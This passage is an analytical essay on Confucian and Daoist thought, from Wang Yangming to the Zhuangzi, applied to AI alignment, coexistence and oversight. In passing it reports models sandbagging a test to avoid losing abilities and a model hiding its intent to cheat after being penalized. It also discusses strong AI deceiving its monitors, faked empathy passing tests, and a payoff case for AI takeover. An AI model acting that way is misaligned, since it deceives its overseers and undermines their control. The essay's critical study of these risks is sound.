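The 2025 paper doesn't apply the fourth sentence, and the lecture translates its key term as "Moral Knowing", which blurs the difference between knowing and doing. That difference is crucial for safety, since an AI might reliably tell good from evil and still do harm. Wang's answer, which Zeng's lecture mentions, is that knowledge and action are one, so someone who fails to act well does not really know. But this doctrine only implies that a harmful AI lacks true moral knowledge, which doesn't protect the people it harms.

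Zeng does agree with Wang on something important, that morality has to grow from within and that rules imposed from outside are not enough. He told a People's Daily commentator in an interview that AI must go from complying with ethics to having morality. A Confucian could say the same about a child's moral education, but so could a Kantian or a parent, so the point doesn't depend on Wang's philosophy.

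Zeng leaves material closer to symbiosis in Wang's philosophy out of the principles, the lecture and the 2025 paper. Meng Peiyuan's *良知与自然* interprets innate knowing as part of the unity of heaven and humanity, with a living connection to the natural world. Peng Guoxiang's *王陽明的「萬物一體」觀及其意義* stresses that Wang's "one body" extends even to inorganic things. But like Wang's regret over broken tiles, this concerns how people treat machines, and Zeng mainly needs to know how machines will treat people.

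### From a robot's hand to moral reasoning

In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues move directly from Wang to Descartes and neuroscience. They use "I think, therefore I am" to argue that a machine can think only if it has a self, then set out a sequence from bodily self-perception to moral behaviour. The lecture links the early stages to experiments by Zeng's group.

| Step | Grounds |
|---|---|
| The machine perceives its own body | Robots that recognize themselves in a mirror, and a model that reproduces the rubber-hand illusion |
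| It distinguishes itself from others and infers what they think | A brain-inspired model of theory of mind |
| It responds to the pain of others | A robot pain model that uses a spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons fire in pulses as real ones do |
| It helps others at a cost to itself | Early experiments with artificial agents, and Churchland's account of mammals |
| It develops moral intuition and then moral reasoning | The expected result of the earlier steps |
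| It keeps these qualities as it becomes superintelligent | A comparison with bringing up a child |

In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, until the rubber hand begins to feel like the person's own. A machine that reproduces the effect has some model of where its body ends. Having such a model is still quite far from being kind, and on his slide Zeng describes the altruism his group has achieved so far as "very initial".

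None of the steps in the table depends on a Confucian or Daoist premise. *由“心”及“智”* (Jin and Liu, 2025) takes a similar approach, working from psychological theories of how people form values and make moral decisions. Liu also co-wrote the other 2025 paper.

The last step is the weakest, because it matters most and rests on an analogy. Zeng and colleagues say developers should treat present-day AI like a child and give it a sense of self and empathy early, so that it still cares about weaker beings when it is strong. But children start with the social instincts that Churchland describes and depend on other people for years. Some still turn out cruel, and none becomes far more powerful than everyone else combined.

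Reasoning from one's own experience to someone else's also works best when the two are alike. Zeng and colleagues want the machine to treat others as it would want them to treat it. A machine that has been paused, copied and edited many times and doesn't mind could sincerely conclude that people wouldn't mind either.

### Building empathy in and keeping people in charge

Zeng's reply to most of these objections is that he doesn't rely on empathy alone. The 2025 paper combines "intrinsic" alignment, in which the machine cares about people, with external oversight, in which people keep the final decision. Automated tools would look for places where the system's values diverge from human ones and explain what they found, so that people could correct the divergences. Each half is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. A system that only obeys rules may fail in a situation nobody foresaw,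 and one that follows its own sense of justice may choose wrongly when values conflict.

This position is much stronger than the 2023 prediction. It requires engineers to create empathy and people to check it. Zeng and colleagues also say that developers must combine the two halves while AI is still controllable, and that there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with people.

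The oversight is hardest to maintain over the most capable systems, where people need it most. Zeng and colleagues reject reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, because people cannot supervise a system much more intelligent than they are. They also worry that a strong AI will deceive the weaker AI that monitors it. Their own automated tools could be deceived in the same way, because a machine with excellent theory of mind that only pretended to feel empathy would know what the tests were designed to detect.

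The standard for the oversight is also unclear. Zeng and colleagues want a superintelligence that stays "fundamentally human-centric", but they see "no reasonable logic" by which it would keep conventional human values. They expect it to work out better values together with people, which is what they mean by "co-alignment". If the machine proposes a change in values and people object, the objection might show that the machine has gone wrong or that people have not adapted yet. The paper gives people the final decision but doesn't explain how they should tell which is true.

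People and AI therefore both have to adapt. In his lecture, Zeng says that aligning people with the future is harder than aligning AI with people, because human minds change slowly. If AI adapts quickly and people adapt slowly, AI will tend to set the direction of change, and people will mostly have to catch up.

Zeng's plan fails if the machine is indifferent from the start, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In China Daily, he advises going more slowly and making safety the first priority, which is sound advice whether or not Wang Yangming was right about the mind. His reason is that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

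### Value symbiosis without the classics

Other Chinese philosophers have argued for coexistence without citing the classics. Xia starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch a battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. Both are on the same wagon, so the robot pulls them out together and the bomb explodes. A second robot works out the consequences of its actions but gets lost in irrelevant ones, such as the effect on the room's colour. A third is still separating relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

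Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia thinks people avoid this trap because their bodies have needs, which make some facts matter more than others. He concludes that a real superintelligence would need a vulnerable body and would form its own values. This argument about bodies is weaker now that most language models, which have no bodies, would spot the bomb. But Xia's main worry, that a machine's own values may be hostile to people, doesn't depend on it.

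Under the first of his two principles, mutual benefit, people and machines each flourish because the other does. Designers would keep them from competing by giving them different niches, because when two species share a niche, one may drive the other to extinction. For example, machines might prefer deserts while people keep the sunny plains. Designers would also give each side skills the other lacks, so that people might generate the electricity that machines run on.

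Mutual recognition means that each side values the other both for its own sake and for its usefulness. Xia takes this idea from the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that people fight for recognition as well as resources, and from Charles Taylor's defence of respect for cultural difference. He adds Edmund Husserl's idea that people experience a shared world, and concludes that machines will need to be capable of empathy to share it.

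Xia's plan conflicts with his own starting point that people can't simply implant values in such a machine, because he wants them to make it prefer deserts and respect human beings. If designers can do that, they have largely solved alignment. He also says that a superintelligence must not become more versatile than people or control the production of every resource, which comes close to saying that nobody should build one. He ends without choosing between halting innovation and pressing ahead.

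Wang and Ma contrast a society with one kind of advanced intelligence, in which each new kind destroys and replaces the last, with a society in which several kinds live together. The first is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, while the second is a positive-sum game, where both can gain. They think people would have no advantage in a zero-sum contest with superintelligence, and so should work towards the second kind of society before superintelligence arrives.

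But they don't specify the payoffs, which the argument depends on. Suppose people and a superintelligence can together produce 10 units of wealth, with 6 going to the machine and 4 to people. Both gain, so the game is positive-sum. But if the machine could seize everything and produce 8 units alone, it would get more by taking over, even though the total would fall. Evolution doesn't rule this out, because natural selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions.

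When Wang and Ma discuss safeguards, they base their hopes on strict laws, independent ethics reviews, and developers who cultivate compassion in AI as early as possible, rather than on game theory. They say these measures would very probably prevent extinction or enslavement, but they give no evidence for that probability. Like Zeng and Xia, they depend on a machine that cares about others, which somebody has to work out how to build.

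Neither article cites a Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist classic. Xia borrows "trans-subjectivity" from Zhao Tingyang, but it is a modern term for understanding between different communities. An argument for coexistence isn't Daoist just because its author is Chinese, so a survey that counted every such author as a representative of Daoism would overstate its influence.

The journal doesn't explain why the classics are missing from Xia's article and from Wang and Ma's. Both appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which also published the article by Wang Qian and Zhang Wei. That article does use traditional principles, including "steering technique by the Dao", but to argue that people should not build everything that technology makes possible.

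## Robin Wang and others on whether a machine can follow the Dao

Naturalness (*ziran*), or being so of itself, gives people a reason to respect an AI only if the AI has a nature of its own. Yi Zeng avoids the question of whether it does by calling superintelligence an extension of evolution. Robin Wang, a philosopher at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, raises it in the title of *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021), a chapter she wrote for Bing Song's project. She wanted to bring ancient Daoist philosophy into the discussion of technologies that had already moved from the laboratory into daily life.

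Wang doubted that AI was close to human intelligence, basing her doubt on four features of what she calls "yinyang intelligence". Such intelligence copes with constant change, deals with an unpredictable future, has parts that relate to one another through degrees of integration, and has an order that emerges instead of following a plan.

Today's systems meet some of the marks better than others. Engineers don't plan the order inside a trained network, and they often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do. Systems fit the mark of constant change less well, because a network's connections usually stay fixed after release, although the system around it can save notes and retrieve them later. But a river in flood also has most of the marks, so they can't be used to judge whether a machine is safe to live beside.

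Wang's other criterion is more useful. She thinks a Daoist would ultimately ask whether AI can bring people closer to the Dao. An AI that cut people off from the natural world, or wiped them out, would be at odds with the Dao. Daoists could welcome an AI that people had redirected towards oneness with themselves, others and nature. An AI can meet this criterion without having a nature of its own, just as Cook Ding's knife could carve oxen without understanding them. Under this criterion, AI is a tool, and responsibility lies with the people who build and use it.

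### The bright machine

Wang comes closer to answering her own question in *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human*, a short essay of April 2026. She starts from a line in chapter 41 of the *Laozi*: "The bright Dao appears dim." Designers build AI to reduce uncertainty, so for a machine ambiguity is noise, and the brighter the system, the better it performs. People can pause before they reach a conclusion, notice when an explanation would distort what it explains, and leave a meaning open. Wang calls this "dim knowing" and argues that machines are incapable of it: "Machines cannot choose to dim themselves." If she is right, a machine can't follow the Dao that the line from the *Laozi* describes.

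The line about the bright Dao makes a different point in its original chapter. The chapter begins with three kinds of student: the best hears of the Dao and practises it, the middling one half believes it, and the worst bursts out laughing. If he didn't laugh, the chapter continues, it wouldn't be the Dao. The paradoxes that follow explain his laughter, because good things tend to look like their opposites to people who judge badly. They describe how the Dao appears, not an ability to dim one's own clarity. Chapter 56, which recommends softening one's glare, would support Wang's point better.

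Her claim about machines is also doubtful. Developers train language models to admit uncertainty and to decline some questions. Wang could reply that the developers have dimmed the machine, but that reply is harder to make about a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception. Without being told to, several leading models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after they read that a high score would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Philosophers can argue over whether the models chose to do this.

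Nobody would call those models wise, either. Dimness can be restraint or concealment, and the two look much the same from outside. Someone who has to decide whether a powerful AI is safe is much better off with a bright machine that shows everything it can do than with a dim one.

### An AI with a role of its own

Wang separates machines from people, but Xie treats them together in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, a September 2026 paper on education. Xie starts from "cultivating reality", the Daoist practice of returning to what one originally is. Xie argues that in schools, learners, teachers, institutions "and AI itself" should not be alienated from their natures, and that each should "fulfill the roles proper to their authentic being".

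Xie has some support for including AI. Daoists of the Tang dynasty (618–907) taught that everything has a "Dao nature", and Xie mentions animals, plants and rocks. If a rock has one, it would be odd to deny it to a computer. But Daoists lived in houses built of cut rock, so having a Dao nature in this very broad sense doesn't settle how anyone may treat a thing.

The paper doesn't explain what role would be proper to an AI. The question is difficult because the paper's definition of naturalness rules out "deliberate contrivance". Engineers deliberately design AIs, so by this definition an AI has no naturalness to be alienated from.

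In the section on self-cultivation, Xie treats AI as a tool. Daoist adepts could not have a device meditate for them, so Xie argues that students should not have one think for them. AI may be a "refined implement", like the furnace in which alchemists prepared elixirs. An alchemist would replace a furnace with a better one without worrying about the old one's authentic being. Later, Xie describes teachers, learners and technology taking part in the "spontaneous generation of understanding", which again makes AI more of a partner.

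Treating AI as an implement fits Xie's advice best. Xie worries mainly that students who hand their thinking to a machine will lose the ability to think critically. Many teachers who have never read the *Laozi* share this worry. The Daoist comparison expresses it well, but the case for the worry rests on research about how students learn.

Xie compares the difficulty of explaining AI, even for its developers, with the elusiveness of the Dao, and recommends revering what people can't fully know over forcing everything to be transparent. That advice could do harm outside the classroom. The *Laozi* treats the Dao as beyond words because it comes before all distinctions, whereas an AI is hard to explain because it contains billions of numbers that nobody has yet worked out how to read. Researchers can make progress on reading them, and they have good reason to try if the AI might be dangerous.

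Xie regards alignment training, which shapes an AI from outside, as compatible with the AI's authentic being. Xie praises Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for using Wang Yangming's idea of genuine knowledge in training, and links this to better results on a test of misaligned behaviour. The link is weak, since Xie's reference for the philosopher's contribution dates from 2022, before Anthropic had released any Claude model, and developers change many things between one model and the next.

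### The ox's nose

Neither Wang nor Xie works through the passages in which Daoists drew a line between heaven and human artifice. The most famous is in chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi*. The Chinese Text Project's *The Floods of Autumn* gives the chapter's opening in Chinese and in Legge's English translation. In it, the Yellow River has flooded so wide that nobody can tell an ox from a horse on the opposite bank. The river god is delighted and believes all the beauty in the world is his, until he travels east and sees the ocean.

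The river god then asks Ruo, the god of the ocean, what is of heaven and what is of man. Ruo answers that heaven gives oxen and horses four feet, while people put a halter on the horse's head and pierce the ox's nose. He warns the river god not to let the human destroy the heavenly.

Ruo says that heaven is inside and the human is outside. This distinction fits an ox, which has a body and a way of life before the farmer arrives. But people also made what is inside an AI, including the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. In Ruo's example, AI belongs with the halter, because removing everything people had added would still leave an ox but would leave nothing of an AI to respect.

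Guo Xiang, who edited the *Zhuangzi* into its present form, interpreted the passage in his commentary in a way that greatly weakened its point. He asked whether people could live without using oxen and horses, or use them without piercing and haltering them. He wrote that the animals do not refuse because heaven has decreed this for them, and that the practice is rooted in heaven even though humans carry it out.

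Guo's reading would permit alignment training even if an AI had a nature, because a suitable restraint could be part of that nature. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that controlled people so skilfully that they stopped resisting could claim that heaven had decreed this too. Guo gives up the better protection that Ruo's warning offers the weaker side.

### The horse trainer

Chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi* makes a much angrier case against training. The Chinese Text Project's *Horses's Hoofs* begins with horses whose hoofs can bear frost and snow and whose hair keeps out the wind. It is their true nature to eat grass, drink water and leap about, and they would have no use for a grand hall.

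Then Bo Le, the legendary judge of horses, announces that he is good at managing them. He brands them, clips them, pares their hoofs, and ties them up in stables, and two or three in ten die. He keeps them hungry and thirsty, makes them gallop in formation, and threatens them with the whip, and by then more than half are dead. Generation after generation, people praise him, as they praise the potter for round pots and the carpenter for straight beams. The chapter compares all three to those who govern the world and, like much of the *Laozi*, is an attack on rulers.

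The author of the Inner Chapters probably did not write Chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi*. A. C. Graham, one of the book's leading translators, assigns the chapter to a group of essays by a writer he calls the "Primitivist". Its hostility to craft therefore belongs to a different strand of early Daoism from the Inner Chapters' admiring portrait of Cook Ding, a craftsman.

Someone who thinks alignment is cruel could liken developers to Bo Le, but the comparison works only if the AI resembles the horses, which had a life they preferred and were visibly harmed by their training. Likening developers to the potter doesn't require the AI to be alive, since the author attributes a nature even to clay, asking whether it wants to fit the compass and the square. But that nature belongs to the clay rather than the pot. For AI, the clay would be the sand that became chips, or perhaps the human writing that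 developers collected, so the injury would be making an AI in the first place.

The later part of the chapter has a better lesson for developers. Left alone, horses know only how to rub necks when pleased and kick when angry. Under the yoke, they learn to break the shaft, slip the bridle and chew through the reins. The author blames Bo Le for teaching horses to behave like thieves.

Something similar happened with AI in 2025, when OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Developers should therefore be careful about what a penalty teaches a model, but the experiment supports that conclusion whether or not a model has a nature.

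### Yan Shi's artificial man

The two chapters of the *Zhuangzi* deal with animals, clay and wood. The closest case of a made thing that behaves like a person is in chapter 5 of the *Liezi*, the third of the well-known Daoist books. King Mu of Zhou is on his way home from the west when a craftsman named Yan Shi introduces a companion he has built. It walks and moves its head like a man, sings in tune when someone touches its chin, and dances in time when someone lifts its hand. The king watches with his concubines, and near the end of the performance it winks at the concubines.

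The king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi, who quickly takes the performer apart. It consists of leather, wood, glue and lacquer, with a full set of artificial organs. The king tries removing organs and finds that the performer can't speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. Delighted, he asks whether human skill can match that of the creator. Two famous inventors of the period hear about it and hardly dare to mention their own skill again.

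The date of the story is uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liezi (Lieh-tzu, cn. 4th cn. B.C.E.)* finds signs that some passages were written after the Qin dynasty ended in 206 BCE, and raises the possibility of Buddhist influence. Ji Xianlin, who read the unity of heaven and humanity as harmony with nature, argued that this story was taken from an Indian Buddhist tale that a monk translated into Chinese in 285 CE.

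People who think a machine can share in the Dao can cite this story, because nobody in it condemns the artificial man as unnatural. The king compares Yan Shi, who made the artificial man, to the power that creates living things. The artificial man's wink is also relevant, since Yan Shi may not have planned it.

But the king admires Yan Shi's skill, and he never suggests that the performer is as it is of itself. When it misbehaves, he threatens its maker. Yan Shi saves his own life by proving that the performer is an artefact, and neither man hesitates to pull out its heart. Another story, in chapter 8 of the *Liezi*, openly criticises such work. A man spends three years carving a leaf that nobody can tell from a real one. Liezi remarks that if heaven and earth took three years over each leaf, few plants would have leaves, and that the sage relies on the Dao's transformations rather than on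 cleverness.

### Made or grown

The classical passages mostly favour those who regard AI as an artefact. On their view, "self-so" excludes contrivance, and all of training is contrived. Engineers choose the network's design, its training text and the score it must improve, and then a program repeatedly adjusts the network to raise that score. The results are contrived even if nobody foresaw them all. Similarly, a potter who wants a crackled glaze and chooses one that shrinks more than the clay as it cools has made a crackled pot, even though he didn't draw the cracks.

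Others think that "grown" is a better word than "made". *Cyber Tao Te Ching*, an engineer's website, points out that nobody programmed GPT to write sonnets. Such abilities "grew, on their own, out of matrix multiplication and gradient descent". Gradient descent adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. The Big Think extract from a book on Chinese thought and AI also suggests that, although Daoists seem to reject machines, effortless action fits this kind of learning, in which engineers let the network find its own rules instead of writing them.

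The website's next claim, that Daoism and deep learning correspond exactly, goes too far. It renders the opening of the *Laozi* as "The behavior that can be coded is not the deepest behavior." The original is about a Dao that words can't capture, so the line about code is a new idea, even if it is a good one.

A stronger argument for growth starts from the fact that everything except the Dao has causes outside itself. A girl speaks Mandarin because her parents do, and a foal exists because of a mare and a stallion. If every outside cause ruled out *ziran*, horses could not have the true nature that chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi* attributes to them. The sage in chapter 64 of the *Laozi* even helps things to be self-so. Anyone who denies *ziran* to AI therefore has to say which outside causes destroy it.

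The answer arguably depends on whether the cause makes a thing fit someone else's plan. Bo Le did this to his horses and the potter does it to clay, but grass and snow don't. Parents do it to some extent. Training does it more thoroughly than any of them, because every change to the network is meant to improve a score that someone chose.

Defenders of growth can reply that developers only wanted a program that predicted text and didn't plan the sonnets. This may be the best case for saying that an AI has something self-so about it. But the same reasoning applies to invented facts and flattery, which developers didn't intend either. If a model's naturalness is whatever its makers did not intend, then respecting it means leaving those faults in.

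A broader argument is that if people are natural parts of the Dao, perhaps their tools are too, as a nest is part of a bird's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Dao as taking on its structure by itself, with people and all other things emerging as natural parts of it. Roger Ames, another contributor to Song's book, suggests "natural intelligence" as a better name for AI because, in Confucian thought, nothing stands outside the one world. *DO AIS LONG FOR A SELF-GENERATING WORLD?*, an essay on Substack, calls AI "simply another entity you interact with within ziran". *The Dao and Nature from the Perspective of Cyberism* (Ning, Zhou and Wang, 2025) extends both the Dao and nature to cyberspace.

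Urbanomic's page for *Machine Decision Is Not Final* is more cautious and raises only the question of whether the ever-changing Dao might be consistent with the evolution of machines. If the Dao is understood broadly, as including everything that happens, it plainly is. But then Bo Le's whip and the dead horses are also part of the Dao. A Daoist who wants to criticize Bo Le needs a narrower sense, in which things can depart from their nature. So does anyone who wants to protect AI from interference, because in the broad sense interference is as natural as leaving things alone.

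### One model in three states

Suppose someone types, "How do I get rid of a wasps' nest?" into three versions of a language model. The first is a base model, trained only to predict how text continues. It might continue with more questions about wasps, or with an argument from a gardening forum. Developers then train the same network on good answers and people's ratings, and this second version explains how to deal with the nest. After some accidents with pesticides, they train it further, and the third version declines and recommends a professional.

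| Version | Best case for calling it natural | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nobody has yet taught it how to treat a user | Engineers have already trained it to imitate writing they selected |
| Helpful model | It fills its proper role, in Xie's phrase | The company chose the role and can change it |
| Restricted model | A suitable halter can belong to a thing's nature, as Guo Xiang held | Nearly any restriction would qualify |

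The base model is the strongest candidate for a machine that follows the Dao. It resembles the uncarved wood that the *Laozi* uses as an image of simplicity, and some evidence suggests that later training changes it only superficially. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from one of OpenAI's models by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than twenty cents.

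But people carved the base model too, by training a network that could at first produce only gibberish. If natural means untouched, the untrained network is more natural than the base model, and the sand used to make the chips is more natural than either.

A base model also lacks a settled character. Given the first half of a letter, it continues in the character of the writer, whether saint or swindler. A horse has likes and dislikes before anyone trains it, but the model gets its first fairly steady character when developers train it to be helpful. If the model ever has a nature in chapter 9's sense, alignment training may help create it.

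Xie's idea of a proper role would favour the helpful model, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop. If the company sells the restricted version to schools, declining to discuss pesticides becomes part of that version's role. A model that a criminal trains to write fraudulent emails also has a role. Someone has to judge whether the role is good, and the model's naturalness doesn't help with that.

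So none of the three is in a natural state, except in the broad sense in which all of them are.

### Respecting AI and respecting people

"Respect its naturalness" is therefore a poor argument against alignment training. If shaping a network from outside is wrong, the first round of training was worse, because it turned random numbers into something that could write. Someone who takes the objection seriously should oppose building the AI at all. It would be inconsistent to train a base model, release it, and then call the absence of further training non-coercive action, because releasing the model is itself an act and its makers are responsible for what follows.

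A better reason for caution is that training might hurt an AI that could suffer. Bo Le's methods are shocking mainly because the horses go hungry and die. If researchers found good evidence that a model was suffering, its developers would have reason to change how they train it, even if it was entirely artificial. Suffering matters in a great many traditions.

Some people who place AI within *ziran* don't want to leave it alone. The Substack essay reports that Yao Zhongqiu, a contributor to the Chinese edition of Song's book, thinks it may be better for AI to develop consciousness. People could then guide it towards a mature sense of self and cultivate its moral sense, as they do with one another. This would involve a good deal of shaping from outside. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* announcement lists his chapter under a Chinese title that borrows Zhang Zai's words about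 all things being his companions.

People have naturalness too, and theirs is much easier to establish. They had ways of living before anyone built an AI, and chapter 9 is ultimately about rulers who spoil those ways of living by managing people. An AI that sorted children by predicted ability, or planned everyone's work and meals for efficiency, would be doing what Bo Le did. Daoists would have good reason to restrain it to protect the people it managed.

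That reason applies to whoever is in control. At present this is the developers, and they can decide to act on it. If a superintelligence took control, people would be in the position of the horses.

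## Daoist warnings about machines, prediction and control

Using a machine can change people long before the machine takes control of them. The classic Daoist statement of this worry is a story about a vegetable garden in chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*. Several modern writers on AI retell it, usually without its ending.

### The gardener and the machine heart

The Chinese Text Project's *Heaven and Earth* gives the whole story in Chinese and in Legge's translation. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, is returning from the south when he sees an old man watering his vegetables. The man has dug a channel to his well and carries the water out in a jar, working very hard for little result. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever with a heavy back end, which can water a hundred plots in a day.

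The gardener gets angry, then laughs. His teacher told him that people who have machines (*jixie*) will have machine-like dealings (*jishi*), and that people with such dealings will develop a "machine heart" (*jixin*). This spoils their simplicity and unsettles their spirit, and the Dao does not stay with them. He says he knows about the well-sweep but would be ashamed to use it.

Legge translates *jixin*, literally "machine heart", as "a scheming mind", which is closer to the sense than an image of gears. Capra (2026) explains in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* that *ji* first meant the trigger of a crossbow or a part of a loom, and came to suggest cunning. The ancient Chinese saw the heart as the seat of thought as well as feeling. Someone with a machine heart therefore looks at everything, including other people, as a means to some result. Graham took the story as a metaphor for this state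 of mind. Krajewska (2012) replies in *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* that the story's author was worried about real machines too.

After his refusal, the gardener asks Zigong how someone who can't govern himself has time to govern the world. Zigong turns pale and walks thirty *li*, about twelve kilometres, before he recovers. He tells his pupils that Confucius taught him to look for great results from little effort, and that he now thinks this is wrong.

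Confucius is less impressed and, in Legge's version, says the gardener only pretends to practise the arts of the earliest age. He says the man knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and governs what is inside him but not what is outside. Someone who had really returned to simplicity could enjoy himself in ordinary society, and would be worth marvelling at. Hashimoto, in *『莊子』天地篇「漢陰丈人説話」に見る解釋の變容*, reports that scholars have usually read this as a criticism of the gardener for turning his back on his times. On that reading, the ideal is to practise *wuwei* in everyday life, perhaps while using a well-sweep.

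But the rebuke depends partly on the translator. The character that Legge renders as "pretence" can also mean "borrow", and in Schipper's translation, which Krajewska quotes, Confucius says only that the gardener must follow "the Arts of Sire Chaos". Legge's Confucius asks what he and Zigong could find worth knowing in those arts, but the Chinese can also mean that the two men aren't good enough to understand the arts. Anyone who quotes the gardener as speaking for Daoism, or Confucius as refuting him, is therefore choosing one reading of an ambiguous text.

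The gardener accepts some technology, since he uses a jar that a potter made and a channel he dug himself. Capra suggests a possible difference, which is that a *ji* sets off a process that continues without anyone. A well-sweep hardly fits this description, because somebody has to pull it, but an AI that works through the night on a task given in one sentence fits it well. The warning may therefore suit AI better than it suited the well-sweep.

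Whether machines make people more calculating is a question of fact, and the gardener's only evidence is his teacher's word. A villager who saves hours by using a well-sweep might spend them scheming for profit, or resting. In *The Zhuangzist Primitivist Attitude*, Villaver and Mandane (2023) draw a more modest lesson from the *Zhuangzi*'s hostility to technology, and one that few people would dispute. They conclude that people should consider what a device does to human nature and the environment before taking a position on it.

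Even if the gardener is right, abstaining can protect his heart only from machines that affect nobody but their users. A woman who has never used AI can still lose a loan because a bank's program scored her badly, and avoiding AI would not protect her from a superintelligence either. Confucius says nearly the same thing about the gardener, that he looks after the inside and neglects the outside.

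### Tools that nobody uses

Chapter 80 of the *Laozi* describes a small country with few people, who own tools that could do the work of ten or a hundred men but don't use them. They have boats and carriages but nowhere they want to go, and armour and weapons but no occasion to display them. They keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. They can hear the dogs and cocks of the next country, yet they grow old and die without having visited it.

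The inhabitants still have their tools and know how they work. Capra stresses that they could use them if they had to, and quotes Wenning (2011), who describes this as the "freedom to not use the technology" they possess. Wenning argues that Daoism is neither a call to return to the past nor a programme for remaking the future.

An AI company could imitate this country, which leaves its boats unused, by training a powerful model and keeping it private. Leaving a tool unused is safe if the tool does nothing by itself and nobody can steal it. A powerful model may not meet these conditions, because a thief could copy the numbers that make it up without the company noticing, and a model that the company runs only for its own staff can still do damage.

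The chapter improves on the gardener's example in one respect. In the Chinese text the ruler brings all this about, so abstaining is a public policy rather than one man's private taste. Yet the policy still depends on the neighbours, who live close enough for their dogs to be heard. If they decide to use their own weapons, the small country is in trouble, and the chapter offers no advice for that case.

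### The tree, the goose and the algorithm

Lu Jun (2025), in *“物物而不物於物”*, finds a warning about AI in a phrase from chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi*: treat things as things, and don't let them treat you as a thing. Lu Jun, a doctoral student of Daoism at Sichuan University, takes this to mean that people should use technology without becoming its servants.

The phrase comes from an answer to a question about staying alive. Zhuangzi passes a huge tree that woodcutters have spared because its timber is worthless. That evening he stays with a friend, who has a goose killed for dinner and chooses the one that can't cackle. The disciples are puzzled that worthlessness saved the tree but doomed the goose. Zhuangzi says he would position himself between worth and worthlessness, then admits that this would not keep him out of trouble either. He says it is better to drift with the Dao, sometimes a dragon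 and sometimes a snake, without caring about praise or blame.

The "things" in the phrase include reputation and success as well as tools. The phrase can reasonably be extended to AI. A courier who drives dangerously to keep up his score in an app is letting a thing treat him as a thing. Zhuangzi's remedy is to want nothing that the world could use to control a person, but Lu Jun doesn't ask this of the courier, who needs the money.

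Lu Jun describes three ways AI weakens people's role in judging and acting. Recommendation and scoring systems determine what is important, so people lose the power to interpret their own values. Watches and household sensors turn the body into a source of data, so people understand their experience through measurements instead of directly. And when a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis from an AI program, it is unclear whether the doctor, the developer or anybody else is responsible.

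Lu Jun proposes four principles with Daoist names as remedies. He derives energy-saving AI from the *Laozi*'s line about the Dao and naturalness, and audits for discrimination from Zhuangzi's equality of things. Both are good proposals, though many people have made them without drawing on Daoism. His use of "the usefulness of the useless" is odder. He takes it to mean that developers should look beyond efficiency and bring AI into art, philosophy and psychological support. But the tree in Zhuangzi's story survived because nobody had a use for it, and this proposal would find new uses for AI in parts of life where it had not been used before.

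Lu Jun's most surprising proposal comes from the principle of *wuwei*: AI systems should monitor themselves, forecast risks and correct their own behaviour, so that they keep serving human welfare even when no person supervises them in real time. The article also wants regulators to assess risky systems before use and keep tracking them afterwards, which is compatible with self-correction as long as somebody can check that it works. Still, the article starts by warning against leaving decisions to machines and ends up letting them decide about their own conduct. Self-regulation would also make AI unlike Cook Ding's knife, although Lu Jun hopes for a symbiosis in which AI serves people as the knife served Ding.

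### The smart knife

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei use the same cook, Ding, to argue that people should leave some machines unbuilt. They imagine a "smart knife" that sees every joint in an ox and cuts by itself, more cleanly than Ding and with less wear on the blade. They question why anyone would want it, since it would be expensive to make and repair. To earn back its cost, the owners would have to bring in oxen from far away and send the meat out. The knife would also replace work that kept Ding healthy and gave him joy.

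They distinguish a small Dao from a great one to explain what is wrong with the smart knife. The small Dao covers the worker, the tool and the object. The great Dao also covers society, the environment, ethics, and physical and mental health. The knife does well by the small Dao but badly by the great one. "Governing technique by the Dao" means judging inventions by the great Dao.

For Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, "following nature" also means banning any invention that restricts or injures what is natural in people, offends their dignity, or harms society and the natural world. They would have engineers and ethicists jointly assess each direction of AI research in advance and stop some of them. They also suggest early warning signs that an ordinary user could notice, such as a product that keeps asking for personal data and legal waivers without making anything easier, or a supplier who blames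 every harm on the uncertainty of the technology.

The knife example is weaker than the conclusion it is meant to support. Costs fall, and in ten years a smart knife may be cheaper than a cook. Unlike Ding, who carves oxen in time to music, most slaughterhouse workers stand in the cold and make the same cut thousands of times a day. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei agree that machines should take over work that ruins people's health, so they need a way to distinguish Ding's job from these.

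Scholars also disagree about what makes Ding admirable. Teschner and Tomasi argue in *Technological Paradigm in Ancient Taoism* that his efficiency, getting the most result from the least effort, makes him a model for living. Zigong said much the same about the well-sweep. Teschner and Tomasi add that Ding's efficiency differs from the kind associated with machines. It seems to lie in how he moves, so he might not want a knife that moved for him.

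Wang Qian and Zhang Wei are least convincing about superintelligence. They say that people who fear rule by AI have turned it into a god. In their view, AI imitates only the slow, step-by-step reasoning of the left side of the brain. They assign intuition and creativity to the right side and say AI can't replace them even in principle. The two-sided brain is a popular simplification. If anything, a neural network that recognizes a face without following explicit steps resembles fast, intuitive thinking. Their argument for halting some research would be stronger without this forecast, because they could add the risks of superintelligence to the harms they count now, such as short-sighted children and lost skills.

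### A philosopher who didn't exist

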